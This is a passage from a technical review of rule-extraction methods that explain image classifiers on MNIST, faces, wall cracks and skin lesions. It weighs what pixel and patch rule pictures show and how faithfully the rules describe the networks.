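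The pictures are less convincing as a demonstration of convolutional rules. A formula with few alternatives often highlights only one pixel, which may be enough to separate the classes but shows little of a digit's shape. Formulas with many alternatives describe the shape better, but they produce too many small pictures to look at individually. Burkhardt and colleagues therefore add these pictures into one image, which resembles an average image and no longer shows which conditions belong together.

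The pictures of digits also use a window as large as the whole 28 × 28 image, because smaller windows did not give interpretable pictures on MNIST. This window fits at only one position, so these are again rules about fixed pixels. The preprint describes the pictures as easier to recognise than the network's own filters. The published version drops this claim and states that showing such an advantage is not the goal.

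### Convolutional Tsetlin machines

Rules about small patterns can also be learned directly from labelled images, without a neural network. *The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues, 2019) does this with a variant of the Tsetlin machine, the classifier whose rules, or clauses, vote for and against each class. In this variant, each clause describes a small patch and votes if at least one patch of the image matches. *Drop Clause* (2021) illustrates this with a 3 × 3 image, which contains four 2 × 2 patches. One clause matches only the upper-left patch, which is enough for it to vote.

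The best test accuracy of the convolutional version on MNIST was 99.4%, while the ordinary Tsetlin machine, whose clauses test fixed pixels, averaged 98.5%.

A clause can also limit where its pattern may occur, because each patch comes with its coordinates. The machine writes a coordinate as that many ones followed by zeros. If there are seven possible columns, numbered 0 to 6, column 4 becomes 111100. A clause that requires the fourth digit to be 1 therefore accepts columns 4, 5 and 6. If it also requires the sixth digit to be 0, it accepts only columns 4 and 5. A clause can thus require a certain corner somewhere in the upper third of the image, which is a useful compromise between a fixed pixel and a pattern that may occur anywhere.

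This flexibility makes the clauses harder to draw. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Shende, Granmo and colleagues, 2025) proposes one picture for a single prediction and another for a whole class. For a single prediction, the method takes the clauses that support the class, copies each clause's pattern to every place where it matches the image, multiplies it by the clause's weight, and adds up the results.

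This picture shows exactly where the supporting patterns occur, but it can misrepresent their influence. A clause that matches at five neighbouring positions appears five times in the picture but votes only once, so a pattern that repeats along a long stroke looks more important than it was. The picture also leaves out the clauses that voted against the class.

Shende and colleagues explain that no exact picture of a whole class is possible, because a clause may match anywhere within a range of positions. They approximate one by counting how often each clause matches at each position during training. Suppose a clause requires a bright pixel, which falls in column 12 in 50% of its matches, column 13 in 30% and column 14 in 20%. The picture then contains three grey pixels with strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A reader could easily mistake these for three weak requirements, but the clause has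 one strict requirement, which a bright pixel in any of the three positions can meet.

Their MNIST model uses 2,500 clauses over patches of 10 × 10 pixels and reaches 98.5% accuracy. They also trained a model to recognise seven attributes of celebrity faces. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, was 86.56%, compared with 88.07% for ResNet50, a standard convolutional network. The face model has 25,000 clauses, each describing a patch of only 3 × 3 pixels in a 64 × 64 image. Such a patch is too small to contain a recognisable part of a face, so a reader has to rely on the combined picture.

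### Scores for patches as conditions

Instead of describing the pixels in a patch, a rule can test how much the patch looks like part of a certain class. Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, obtain such rules for MNIST in five steps:

1. They cut each digit into all its patches of 7 × 7 pixels, moving the window by one pixel at a time. This gives 22 × 22 = 484 patches per digit, or about 29 million for the training set.
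2. They train a small *patch network* to predict the digit from a single patch and the coordinates of its upper left corner. It is right for only 51% of the test patches, since 49 pixels often contain too little of a digit to identify it.
3. The patch network gives every patch a probability for each of the ten digits. Together with the 784 pixels, these 4,840 probabilities make 5,624 numbers per image.
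4. They train a *main network* to classify the whole digit from these numbers. It begins with the frozen staircase layer described earlier, which here covers the probabilities as well as the pixels.
5. They run FidexGlo on the main network. The conditions of the resulting rules can test either pixels or patch probabilities.

The main network classifies 99.61% of the test digits correctly, while VGG networks trained on the images alone averaged 99.56%, so the extra input does not reduce accuracy. It does add training time, because the patch network took about 21 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with four and a half for the main network.

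Boutay and colleagues draw a rule by marking its conditions on an image that it covers. A square marks a condition on a patch, and a single coloured pixel marks a condition on a pixel. As with the dots, green stands for a lower limit and red for an upper one. They also print a copy of the image for each condition, with the class and threshold written above it, so readers can tell strict thresholds from loose ones. This is practical because the rules average only three or four conditions.

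One rule for the digit zero has four conditions. Three green squares mark patches that must look like part of a zero, and for one of them the probability of a zero must be above 67.65%. A red pixel marks a position where the brightness must be below 0.11. The rule covers 3,362 of the roughly 6,000 zeros in the training set, more than half, and makes no errors on the training or test images. The two zeros the paper prints with this rule have different shapes. A patch condition allows this variation because different pieces of an arc can all receive a high score for zero, whereas a pixel condition needs ink in one exact place.

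Patch conditions can also test for a digit other than the one the rule predicts. In a rule for the digit nine, three green squares around the loop test the probability of a nine, while a red square at the bottom requires a low probability of an *eight*. Boutay and colleagues explain that an eight could satisfy the three green conditions because its upper loop looks much the same, and that the red square excludes it where the two digits differ. Removing the red condition and counting how many eights the rule then covers would test this explanation.

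The same nine also satisfies another rule, which requires a low probability of a four at the top right, marked by a red square. Boutay and colleagues point out that a four usually has no ink there, while the other parts of the nine that the rule tests could also belong to a four. A pixel rule could exclude eights and fours too, but the reader would have to work out from the positions of the dots which digit each condition is meant to exclude.

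About 86% of the main network's inputs are patch probabilities, and FidexGlo considers a random 5% of the inputs at each step, so most of its candidates are patches. The large number of squares in these pictures therefore does not by itself show that patches are more useful than pixels. The experiments with faces give better evidence that patches have to be informative to appear in a rule. With patches of 8 × 8 pixels, one rule for happy faces had three squares on and around the mouth and cheek, and a pixel at the corner of an eye. With smaller patches, the rules contained only pixels, even though smaller patches are more numerous. Boutay and colleagues suggest that the smaller patches contain too little information.

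### What the squares leave unexplained

Anyone who has the image can check a pixel condition such as "at most 0.11", but a patch condition such as "probability of zero above 67.65%" depends on the output of another neural network. The picture shows where the patch is and which class it should resemble, but no longer shows which pixels must be bright or dark.

Even the colour is easy to misread. In an overlay of pixel conditions, a green dot usually lies on ink, but a green square can lie on an empty area. Suppose the patch in the middle of the frame is blank in 70% of zeros and in 3% of the images of every other digit. If all ten digits are equally common, a blank patch there belongs to a zero with probability

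```
0.70 / (0.70 + 9 × 0.03) = 72%
```

A patch network that had learned this would give the blank patch a score high enough for the rule above. In the corner of the frame, where almost every digit is blank, the same patch should score about 10%. The network can score the same patch differently in different places because it receives the coordinates as well as the pixels. A high score may therefore depend as much on the patch's position as on its content, and the picture does not show how much each contributes.

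The class named in a condition also describes the patch's contents poorly. One of Boutay and colleagues' rules for trucks in CIFAR-10 tests the probability that a patch at the front of the truck is a *frog*. They suggest this is because of the brown, grey and blue colours there, which a reader could not guess from the word "frog" alone.

The average of the images a rule covers always satisfies the rule's pixel conditions, but it may fail the patch conditions, because the patch network can score a blurred average of several patches lower than each of those patches. For a rule with patch conditions, it is therefore safer to look at the covered images than at their average.

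Printing a few training patches from the same position, with scores just above and just below the threshold, would help a reader see what kind of change makes a patch fail the condition. Translating each score into pixel rules, as Bologna and Fossati did for the filter responses in their network, would be more complete. But each rule they translated needed more than a hundred pixel rules, far too many to put next to a square.

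### Conditions on filters and prototypes

Some methods don't use pixel positions. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, extract rules from a convolutional network that classifies photographs of roads. They add up each filter's output over the whole image and count the filter as "on" if the total is above its average for the training images. The total doesn't depend on where in the photograph the filter's pattern appears. They name a filter by looking at the ten training images that activate it most strongly. One resulting rule is that a photograph with "Crowd" and without "Grass" shows a street.

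Rules over filters are much easier to read than a list of pixels, and they can help explain a network's mistakes. One rule classifies a scene as a desert road if it has grass but none of the three patterns associated with trees. Both the network and the rules misclassified a forest road as a desert road, apparently because it had too few trees to activate the tree filters.

However, the reader has to trust the filters' names. Townsend and colleagues found some filters hard to name and settled for "Grey" and "TreesMisc". Even "Crowd" is less certain than it sounds, because the name comes from the ten images with the strongest responses, while the filter counts as on whenever its response is above average. If the responses were spread evenly around the average, the filter would be on for half of all images, and many of those might contain no crowd.

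In *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) apply a similar idea to the vision transformer, a network that compares all patches of an image with one another. They replace its last layer with 128 neurons, train these to be either on or off, and learn an ordered rule list from them. An algorithm names each neuron. It takes the ten images that activate the neuron most strongly, finds the areas the neuron responds to, and chooses the object whose hand-drawn outlines overlap most with those areas.

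Both papers classify images of desert roads, forest roads and streets. Townsend and colleagues needed 25 rules with 127 conditions in total and classified 90.3% of the test images correctly. Padalkar and Gupta needed three rules with one condition each and reached 99%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Padalkar and Gupta's transformer had already been trained on a large collection of photographs, while Townsend and colleagues trained their network from scratch.

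The short rules depend heavily on the neurons' names, some of which are clearly wrong. In Padalkar and Gupta's list for the three kinds of road, the only rule for streets has the condition "food cart". The list is right 99% of the time, so it must recognise nearly all streets. Most streets have no food cart, so the neuron must respond to something much more common. In their list for ten kinds of room, two different neurons are named "bed", and an image that activates both can be classified as a home office. That list is still 94% accurate, which suggests that the names are wrong, not the rules. Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that some names are misleading because neurons in a transformer often respond to several things at once, and they recommend also looking at the highlighted areas.

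Showing a picture instead of a name avoids part of this problem. In *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, the study of images from the digestive tract, a doctor can look at the real patch of tissue that stands for each prototype. The study also used the prototypes to check artificial images. One prototype was the closest match for 10% of the patches in real images of polyps, but for none of the patches in polyp images generated by StyleGAN. A doctor can see from that prototype what kind of tissue StyleGAN fails to produce.

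The reader still has to trust the network's measure of similarity, because the picture does not show whether two patches are similar in colour, texture or lighting. Prototype labels can also be wrong. In the classification tasks, training treated every patch from an image with a lesion as abnormal, including the healthy tissue around the lesion, so a prototype labelled "abnormal" may show healthy tissue. A doctor might notice this from the picture, but the study leaves tests with clinicians to future work.

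## What the pictures have shown about digits, faces and skin lesions

Most published pictures that mark a pixel rule's thresholds on its average image come from three papers by Guido Bologna and his co-authors. The number of training images used for each picture varies greatly.

| Images | Source | Classifier | Test accuracy | Training images per pictured rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fives and eights | Bologna and Hayashi | DIMLPs, single and in ensembles | 98.6–99.5% | up to 1,705 |
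| All ten digits | Bologna and Fossati | small convolutional network | 99.4% | up to 107 |
| Happy and unhappy faces | *Fidex and FidexGlo* | VGG | 90.8% | 27 to 31 |
| Walls with and without cracks | *Fidex and FidexGlo* | VGG | 99.9% | 4,429 and 4,549 |
| Benign and malignant skin lesions | Bologna and Fossati | small convolutional network | 82% | 3 to 6 |

In all of them, red dots mark upper limits and green dots mark lower ones.

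### Dark pixels next to the strokes

Bologna and Hayashi found that their rules often test pixels close to the edge of the digit, and that many of these tests require the pixel to be dark. Pictures of the rules for the digit 5 have mostly red dots, many in the gaps around the strokes, while those for the digit 8 tend to have more green dots. The pictures looked much the same for deep networks and for ensembles of shallow ones.

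Bologna and Fossati saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on all ten digits. They printed 16 pixel rules for each of four digits. For the 1, most dots are red and lie along the edge of the stroke. For the 2, most red dots are in the hollow between the upper and lower parts, and no dots are above or below the digit. Nearly every picture of a 7 has at least one green dot at the top left, with several red ones near the edges. The pictures of the 8 have several red dots in the lower hole, and some have another dot in the upper hole.

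They treat these places as features that matter for the classification. For example, they suggest explaining an eight as having several tested pixels in the lower hole and at least one in the upper hole. However, in the two-step method these pixel rules separate the images covered by one filter rule from all other images, not eights from other digits. That filter rule covers only 496 images, so the others include thousands of eights. A red dot in the lower hole may exclude ones and sevens, but it may also exclude eights with a smaller lower loop. Removing the condition and checking which additional images the rule then covers would show which ones it excludes.

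### Does the network look for missing ink?

The many red dots suggest that the network recognises digits partly by where ink is absent. Bologna and Hayashi describe the conditions this way, but add that it makes no difference whether a condition detects absence or presence. This seems reasonable when there are only two classes. For example, if the network's answer changes from "five" to "eight" when a pixel at the upper right rises above 0.4, the rule for the five has a red dot there and the rule for the eight has a green one, but both dots represent the same boundary.

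The shapes of the two digits also explain why fives have more red dots, because a rule for fives has to exclude the extra ink of an eight. Almost any accurate set of rules for these two digits would show the same contrast. The dots near the edges have a similar explanation. Pixels far from the digit are black in every image, so testing them doesn't help tell the digits apart, but pixels just outside a typical stroke contain ink in some images and not in others.

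The pruning step in the 2017 algorithm could increase the number of red dots, because it favours removing conditions whose removal lets the rule cover more images. Suppose a rule for fives requires ink at the sharp top left corner and no ink at the upper right, and either condition alone would exclude every eight. Strokes vary in position, so perhaps only 40% of fives have ink at the first pixel, while 85% have none at the second. If the two are independent, the rule covers 340 of 1,000 fives. It would cover 850 without the first condition, but only 400 without the second. The algorithm therefore removes the ink condition, shown as a green dot, and keeps the no-ink condition, shown as a red dot, even if the network relies equally on both pixels.

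Pruning can't be the whole explanation, because Fidex doesn't prune and its pictures also contain many red dots. In *Fidex and FidexGlo*, a rule for the digit four has two red dots in the gap between the upper strokes, three more beside the stem and three green dots on the digit. A rule for zero has green dots on the left arc and red ones in the hole. But Fidex has its own bias towards upper limits, because its rules have to cover the starting image and most pixels in an MNIST digit are black, which makes most of the available conditions upper limits.

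These two rules made no mistakes on the 103 fours and 183 zeros they cover in the test set. That is good evidence that the rules are reliable for such images, but it doesn't show that the network responds to missing ink. None of the three papers includes a direct test, which would add ink to a five at the red dots, add the same amount elsewhere along the strokes, and compare how often the network changes its answer.

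### Fives that pass for eights

Bologna and Hayashi also show five test digits that the network, the rules or both misclassified, each next to the average image of the rule it satisfied. Only the network is right on three of them, only the rule is right on one, and both are wrong on one. Their published averages let readers estimate how common each kind of error is.

| Network | Rule | Examples printed | Estimated number among 1,866 test digits |
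|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | 3 | 66 |
| wrong | wrong | 1 | 8 |
| wrong | right | 1 | 1 |

The deep networks misclassified about nine test digits on average, and the rules disagreed with them on about 67. The two agreed on a wrong answer for about eight digits, so the networks were wrong in only about one of the disagreements. Since there are only two classes, the rules were wrong in the rest. The single example in which the rule corrects the network is therefore unusual.

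Bologna and Hayashi try to explain the three cases where only the rule is wrong. They argue that a five satisfies a rule for eight because the rule has too few conditions near the borders of the digit. If the network had created more of them, the rule would be more specific to eights and would probably exclude the five.

This is plausible, but it is an odd explanation because the network classified these fives correctly. The algorithm may have pruned the missing conditions from the rule. Pruning preserves only the classification of training images, and these fives were not in the training set. Checking whether each five satisfies the unpruned rule would show whether pruning caused the error.

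The number of conditions alone doesn't seem to explain such errors. Rules from bagged ensembles, whose members train on different random samples of the data, have slightly fewer conditions than those from deep networks, yet they disagree with their networks only a third as often. Each also covers three times as many training images. The diagnosis could still be right, because it also concerns where the conditions are. But adding conditions would make each rule cover fewer images, which might leave more digits without a rule.

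When the rule and the network are both wrong, the rule's picture may help to explain the network's mistake, because it shows conditions under which the network usually gives that answer. The picture can't explain why the network failed when only the rule is right.

### Smiles

For faces, *Fidex and FidexGlo* uses 28,709 greyscale training photographs of 48 × 48 pixels. Of these, 7,215 show happy people, and the rest form an "unhappy" class that combines anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and neutral expressions. VGG classified 90.8% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 75% for always answering "unhappy".

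The paper shows three rules for "happy". One covers 27 training images, with red dots at the corners of a smiling mouth and a green dot on the teeth. The rule described earlier covers 31 and also tests the teeth, along with a corner of the mouth and a cheek fold. The third covers 29, with dots on the teeth, around the lips and on an eye. The paper concludes that the rules pick out teeth and skin folds, which are typical of happy expressions.

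The dots on the teeth are probably not a coincidence. If the teeth take up 36 of the 2,304 pixels and a rule has six dots in random positions, there is a 9% chance that at least one dot lands on them. The chance of this happening in all three rules is less than one in a thousand. This calculation doesn't apply if the rules were chosen because they had dots on the teeth, and the paper doesn't explain how they were chosen.

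The other dots are weaker evidence. A face fills most of a cropped photograph, so almost any dot lies on a nameable feature, such as the chin or the forehead. The three rules also have at least six conditions each, compared with an average of 4.4 for the whole rule set, so a more typical rule would give the reader less to recognise. A dot on the teeth in the average image may also miss them in a particular photograph, as the misplaced dots on one test face showed.

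The test set doesn't help much, because the three rules cover only eight, six and eight test faces, and the paper doesn't report how many of these are happy. Even if all eight faces covered by one rule were happy, the rule could still be wrong for up to 31% of the new faces it covers (the upper 95% confidence limit). Boutay and colleagues' patch rule, which has squares on the mouth and cheek, supports the general idea that the mouth matters. Darkening the teeth in photographs of smiling people and running VGG again would test it directly.

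### Cracks

The crack data consist of 40,000 photographs, half showing cracks, which the researchers reduced to 64 × 64 grey pixels. The two pictured rules each cover more than a quarter of the cracked walls in the training set. Each picture has a red dot on a small dark area of the average image and a green dot on the bright background. *Fidex and FidexGlo* concludes that VGG detects a dark area in the central part of the image and a bright area elsewhere.

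The combination makes sense because a dark pixel alone could belong to a dark wall, and the bright pixel makes that less likely. However, the dark area in the average image follows largely from the rule itself. Averaging erases most of each crack, but the pixel with the red dot is the only place where all the covered images must be dark.

The rule also probably does not describe VGG's strategy. VGG classifies 99.9% of the test images correctly, so it must recognise many cracks that miss this pixel. Other rules cover those cracks. Shifting the photographs by a few pixels would test this, because many cracks would no longer satisfy the rule but VGG might still recognise them.

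The paper also reports that rules for walls without cracks have many more conditions, as one would expect from a sensible rule set. If cracks could appear in only four places, a rule could identify a cracked wall from one dark place, but it would have to check all four to identify an intact wall.

### Skin lesions

The skin-lesion experiment used 2,637 training and 660 test photographs, about 55% of them benign. Bologna and Fossati made 28 × 28 grey versions by averaging blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and they acknowledge that this may hide something visible in the originals. However, the reduction lowered accuracy only slightly. Their convolutional networks averaged 82% on the small grey images, compared with about 84–85% for networks that used VGG's responses to the full colour photographs.

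Bologna and Fossati picked one rule over filter responses for each class, malignant and benign, and translated both into pixel rules. The malignant rule is right for 87.5% of the 48 test images it covers, and the benign rule is right for 90.3% of its 31. In the malignant pictures, most red dots are inside the dark lesion and nearly all green dots are on the lighter skin, often close to the lesion's outline. The benign pictures have fewer red dots in the dark regions. Bologna and Fossati suggest that the number of red dots in the main dark area could indicate malignancy, perhaps because the dots mark irregular patches.

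The evidence for this is thin. Each pictured rule covers three to six training images, and one covers the four dissimilar lesions described earlier. When a lesion satisfies several rules, its picture shows the dots from all of them, so many red dots may only mean that many rules apply. Bologna and Fossati don't count the dots over all the rules to check whether the classes differ. They admit that, apart from these dots, it is generally difficult to tell what separates the two classes. Readers can judge whether a dot on a digit is in a sensible place because they know what an eight looks like. Few readers know this much about malignant lesions, and the grey images leave out colour.

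### The top left corner

One rule for classifying a skin lesion as "benign" has red dots in the top left corner of the photograph, where there is normally no lesion. It requires the corner pixel to be below 0.75 and its diagonal neighbour to be below 0.77, and it also tests the pixel next to the corner in the top row. Together, these three pixels cover less than half a percent of the original photograph.

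Bologna and Fossati then plotted histograms of the two diagonal pixels' brightness in benign and malignant training images. The classes differ clearly below 0.5, and for the corner pixel also between 0.6 and 0.75. A substantial number of benign photographs are grey or dark in this corner, which Bologna and Fossati say could be related to how the photographs were taken. This is the clearest case of a rule picture revealing a flaw in the data. The picture drew attention to these pixels, and the histograms confirmed the difference between the classes without using the rule or the network.

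The histograms don't show how much the network relies on the corner, though. The extraction algorithm searches for pixels that separate certain training images, and the corner would be useful for this even if the network gave it little weight. Brightening the corner of benign photographs and running the network again would show how much the corner affects its output.

Bologna and Fossati also compare one benign photograph's pixel rule with a rule from a decision tree trained directly on the images. Both have a red dot near the top left corner, and two other pairs of dots are close together. Since the tree never used the network, this supports the view that the corner difference comes from the data. It is weak evidence that the two methods generally agree. If eight dots in one picture and six in the other were placed at random, about 1.5 pairs would lie within two pixels of each other on average,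 and three or more such pairs would occur about one time in five. The tree is also a much poorer classifier, with an average accuracy of about 70%.

### Dark corners in other collections

Dark corners were already a known problem. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) lists them among the visible traces of image capture, along with marker ink and gel bubbles. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues, 2023) attributes them to the round lens of the dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that doctors press against the skin. Zooming in or cropping the photograph can remove them. The lens would normally darken all four corners, so a rule that tests one corner gains little by testing the others.

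*CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) explains how the dark ring in a lesion photograph can mislead a classifier. The ring's shape differs between devices, and therefore between clinics, so it indicates where the photograph was taken. If one clinic contributes mostly benign cases, a network can use the dark corners in that clinic's photographs as evidence that a lesion is benign.

Dark corners can also be more common in photographs of melanoma, a dangerous type of skin cancer, than in those of other lesions. Pewton and Yap (2022), in *Dark Corner on Skin Lesion Image Dataset*, inspected 9,810 photographs by hand, half of them of melanomas. They found dark corners in 2,062 melanoma photographs and 569 others. In that collection, a rule that classified every lesion photographed with dark corners as harmless would miss a melanoma in 78% of those cases. Reports about rulers in the photographs also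 conflict. Attia and Mukherjee associate them with malignant lesions, because doctors measure the ones that worry them, while *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites research that links them to benign ones.

It is less clear how much dark corners affect accuracy. When Pewton and Yap removed them from the photographs, accuracy changed only slightly, although the networks' heat maps were more concentrated on the lesions. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) reports hand-labelling 2,594 photographs for seven kinds of artefact, including dark corners. None was strongly correlated with the diagnosis, but the paper warns that a network may combine several weak clues into a considerable bias. A rule picture could easily miss this, because a rule with a handful of conditions can include only a few of the clues.

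Pewton and colleagues tested a remedy by adding artificial dark corners to the training photographs of both classes. On 4,124 test photographs with real dark corners, the resulting networks performed better than one trained on clean photographs, mainly because they misclassified fewer harmless lesions as melanomas. Adding the same artificial corners to photographs of malignant lesions could provide the missing test of Bologna and Fossati's network. If the network then classified more of those lesions as benign, it would be using the corner marked in its rule picture.

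## How faithfully the pictured rules describe the classifier

A rule that tests the corner of a skin photograph is good evidence about the network only if the rules describe it well. The usual measure of this is fidelity. The rule sets below have 100% fidelity on the training images by design, so the published figures come from test images.

| Images | Classifier | Source | Rules | Conditions per rule | Training images per rule | Fidelity |
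|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fives and eights | bagged DIMLPs | Bologna and Hayashi | 262 | 7.4 | 195 | 98.8% |
| Fives and eights | arced DIMLPs | Bologna and Hayashi | 886 | 7.5 | 57 | 96.5% |
| Fives and eights | deep DIMLP | Bologna and Hayashi | 879 | 7.7 | 62 | 96.4% |
| Ten digits, 11 × 11 pixels | three DIMLPs | Bologna and Fossati | 7,144 | 9.1 | – | 90.7% |
| Ten digits | VGG | *Fidex and FidexGlo* | 6,064 | 5.6 | – | 96.4% |
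| Happy and unhappy faces | VGG | *Fidex and FidexGlo* | 6,765 | 4.4 | – | 93.1% |
| Walls with and without cracks | VGG | *Fidex and FidexGlo* | 1,104 | 14.2 | – | 99.3% |
| Ten digits | patch method | Boutay and colleagues | 1,825 | 3.2 | 473 | 99.1% |
| Happy and unhappy faces | patch method | Boutay and colleagues | 7,277 | 3.8 | 23 | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | patch method | Boutay and colleagues | 22,233 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 76.6% |

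In an arced ensemble, each new member trains mostly on images that earlier members got wrong. A dash means the paper gives no figure. The table leaves out the two-step method because its rules test filter responses instead of pixels. That method reaches 98.2% on MNIST with 1,734 rules and 94.5% on skin lesions with 222 rules.

The deep DIMLPs are more accurate than the bagged ones, but they need over three times as many rules, which match them less well. Bologna and Hayashi conclude that more complex models are harder to approximate with rules. The variety of the images matters even more. An average CIFAR-10 rule covers about six of the 5,000 training images in its class. Boutay and colleagues explain that a cat can appear in any position, size and orientation, whereas digits and faces are usually centred. Patches seem to help with digits but not with faces. For digits, the patch rule set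 is less than a third the size of the one for VGG.

### Sixteen pictures out of hundreds

Bologna and Hayashi show pictures of 16 (3.7%) of the 431 rules from one bagged ensemble. Sixteen pictures would show 1.8% of the rules for an average deep DIMLP and 0.07% of the 22,233 rules for CIFAR-10. Together, 16 average CIFAR-10 rules cover at most 100 of the 50,000 training images. Reading all the CIFAR-10 rules at one minute each would take 370 hours.

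If the rules shown in a figure each cover many images, their share of the images can be much larger than their share of the rules. *Fidex and FidexGlo* prints three MNIST rules out of about 6,064, for the digits one, zero and four. These three are 0.05% of the rules but cover 528 of the 10,000 test images, or 5.3%.

A figure can show a whole rule set if the network is simple enough. Bologna and Hayashi trained some networks on only 1,000 of the 11,272 fives and eights and stopped the training early. The bagged ensembles of these networks gave 47 rules on average, and one figure shows every rule from one ensemble. However, these ensembles classified 94.6% of the test digits correctly, compared with 98.6% for the fully trained ones, so the figure describes a less accurate classifier.

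### Uncovered images count as agreement

When no rule covers an image, Boutay and colleagues use the network's own answer and count this as agreement between the rules and the network. An empty rule set would therefore have a fidelity of 100%.

The correction is simple because all the disagreements must be on covered images. If F is the reported fidelity and d is the share of images that no rule covers, then

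```
fidelity on covered images = 1 − (1 − F) / (1 − d) = (F − d) / (1 − d)
```

For CIFAR-10, F is 76.55% and d is 24.42%, so the result is 52.13/75.58, or about 69%. The last column of the next table shows F − d, the share of *all* test images for which some rule gives the network's answer.

| Rule set | Reported fidelity | Uncovered images | Fidelity on covered images | Covered and in agreement |
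|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fives and eights, bagged | 98.83% | 0.7% | 98.8% | 98.1% |
| Fives and eights, deep | 96.43% | 3.4% | 96.3% | 93.0% |
| Ten digits, patches | 99.05% | 2.1% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Faces, patches | 91.49% | 16.0% | 89.9% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, patches | 76.55% | 24.4% | 69.0% | 52.1% |
| Ten digits, 65 widest rules | 99.09% | 70.6% | 96.9% | 28.5% |
| Ten digits, 200 widest rules | 97.70% | 53.0% | 95.1% | 44.7% |
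| Ten digits, 400 widest rules | 96.26% | 40.4% | 93.7% | 55.9% |

The last three rows come from one experiment in which Bologna and Hayashi extracted rules from a small ensemble for all ten digits and kept only the widest. They draw 64 of the 65 widest rules in a single figure. Despite a reported fidelity of 99.09%, the figure gives an incomplete picture of the classifier, because 7,057 of the 10,000 test images satisfy none of the 65 rules.

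Adding rules covers more images but lowers the reported fidelity. The 65 widest rules disagree with the ensemble on 91 of the 2,943 images they cover, or about one in 32. The next 135 rules cover another 1,760 images and add 139 disagreements, about one for every 13 new images. The 200 rules after that add one disagreement for every nine new images. Bologna and Fossati kept all 7,144 rules for a similar ensemble and measured a fidelity of 90.7%. Narrow rules are evidently less reliable than wide ones, so a figure of the widest rules shows the most faithful part of the rule set.

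*Fidex and FidexGlo* doesn't report how many test images were uncovered in its image experiments. For MNIST, the rules disagree with VGG on 3.6% of all test images. The corrected fidelity would be 96.0% if 10% of the test images were uncovered, and 94.9% if 30% were.

Even the corrected figures overstate how often individual rules agree with the network, because an image can satisfy rules for several classes. Bologna and Fossati count this as agreement if at least one of the rules gives the network's class, and FidexGlo discards the others. Among the patch rules for CIFAR-10, an average image satisfies 1.96 rules for the network's class and 0.94 for other classes, so about a third of the rules it satisfies disagree with the network. For MNIST the averages are 14.45 and 0.06, so the share is only 0.4%. For a reader comparing a single rule's picture with an image, this share matters more than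 the fidelity of the whole rule set.

The uncovered images are also harder than average. Judging from the accuracies that Boutay and colleagues report, their network misclassified about seven of the 213 uncovered MNIST test digits, compared with about 32 of the other 9,787. About a fifth of the network's errors were on the 2% of images for which the rule set has no picture. Fidex can build a new rule for any of these images, but it builds the rule around that image to give the network's predicted class, so their agreement on that image is not evidence that the rule is good.

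### Different pixels, equal fidelity

Two rules can have the same fidelity and test different pixels. Suppose a network calls an image an eight if pixel p is bright and a five if it is dark, and ignores the neighbouring pixel q. In every training image, p and q are either both bright or both dark. The following rules then cover the same training images and both have perfect fidelity:

```
IF p > 0.5 THEN eight
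IF q > 0.5 THEN eight
```

The average images are identical too. The pictures differ only in the position of the green dot, which is one pixel over in the second picture and marks a pixel that the network ignores.

With random dropout, chance determines whether pixel p or pixel q gets the dot. In the MNIST experiments, Fidex ignored 80% of the pixels at each step. It would be able to consider p but not q about 16% of the time, and q but not p equally often, so each pixel would be about equally likely to get the dot.

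A training image in which p is dark and q is bright would show that the second rule is wrong. But Fidex never removes a condition once it has added it, so if the rule already has a condition on q, Fidex may exclude that image by adding a condition on a third pixel. The finished rule would again have perfect fidelity, but two of its dots would be on pixels that the network ignores.

Rerunning the extraction would show how much a picture depends on such luck. One could run Fidex 20 times on the same network and image, with a different random seed each time, and record how often each pixel gets a green or a red dot. In the example, p and q would each get a green dot in about half of the runs. A picture of these frequencies would show two half-strength dots, correctly suggesting that this small area matters but the exact pixel is uncertain.

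The number of marks that two runs share should be compared with the number expected by chance. If each run marks eight of 784 pixels at random, two runs share 0.08 marks on average. If only 200 pixels are useful for telling the digits apart and the marks are drawn at random from those, the average rises to 0.32. Sharing three or four marks would therefore clearly indicate stability. If the runs share few exact pixels but their marks fall in the same areas, a reader can trust the areas.

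The test takes little computing time for a single picture. Boutay and colleagues needed about eight hours on 48 processors to extract rules for 60,000 digits, or roughly 24 seconds of one processor's time per digit. Twenty runs for one digit would take one processor about eight minutes. Each extraction for the whole of CIFAR-10 took 52 hours, so repeating it 20 times on the same machine would take 43 days.

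The published evidence on stability covers how many rules there are, not which pixels they use. *Fidex and FidexGlo* reports a mean of 6,064 rules over ten trials with VGG on MNIST, with a standard deviation of only 34, but the rules could still have used entirely different pixels in each trial. Boutay and colleagues ran their experiment only once because of the cost, and expect little variation. When a reviewer asked how others could reproduce the results in *Fidex and FidexGlo*, Bologna and his co-authors replied that each training run had taken its random seed from the operating system. Another laboratory could therefore repeat the experiment but probably would not get the same pictures.

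A picture that stays the same from run to run can still be wrong. Without dropout and with the pixels in a fixed order, Fidex might mark q in all 20 runs only because q comes before p. The test should therefore also change the order of the pixels or leave out some of the training images. To find out which pixel the network uses, one has to change p and q separately in some images and run the network again.

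### The rest of the box

A rule can agree with the network on every training image in its box and still fail elsewhere in the box. A small artificial network with three pixels, whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, shows how this happens. It computes the score

```
s = 2·x₁ − x₂ − x₃
```

and answers "ring" if s is above 0 and "bar" otherwise. Suppose that x₂ and x₃ are never brighter than 0.3 in the training images. The rule "if x₁ > 0.4, then ring" then has perfect fidelity, because every covered training image has a score above 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.2. But the box also contains the image (0.5, 1, 1), which has a score of −1 and is a bar for the network. If every point in the box is equally likely, the rule is wrong for about 24% of them.

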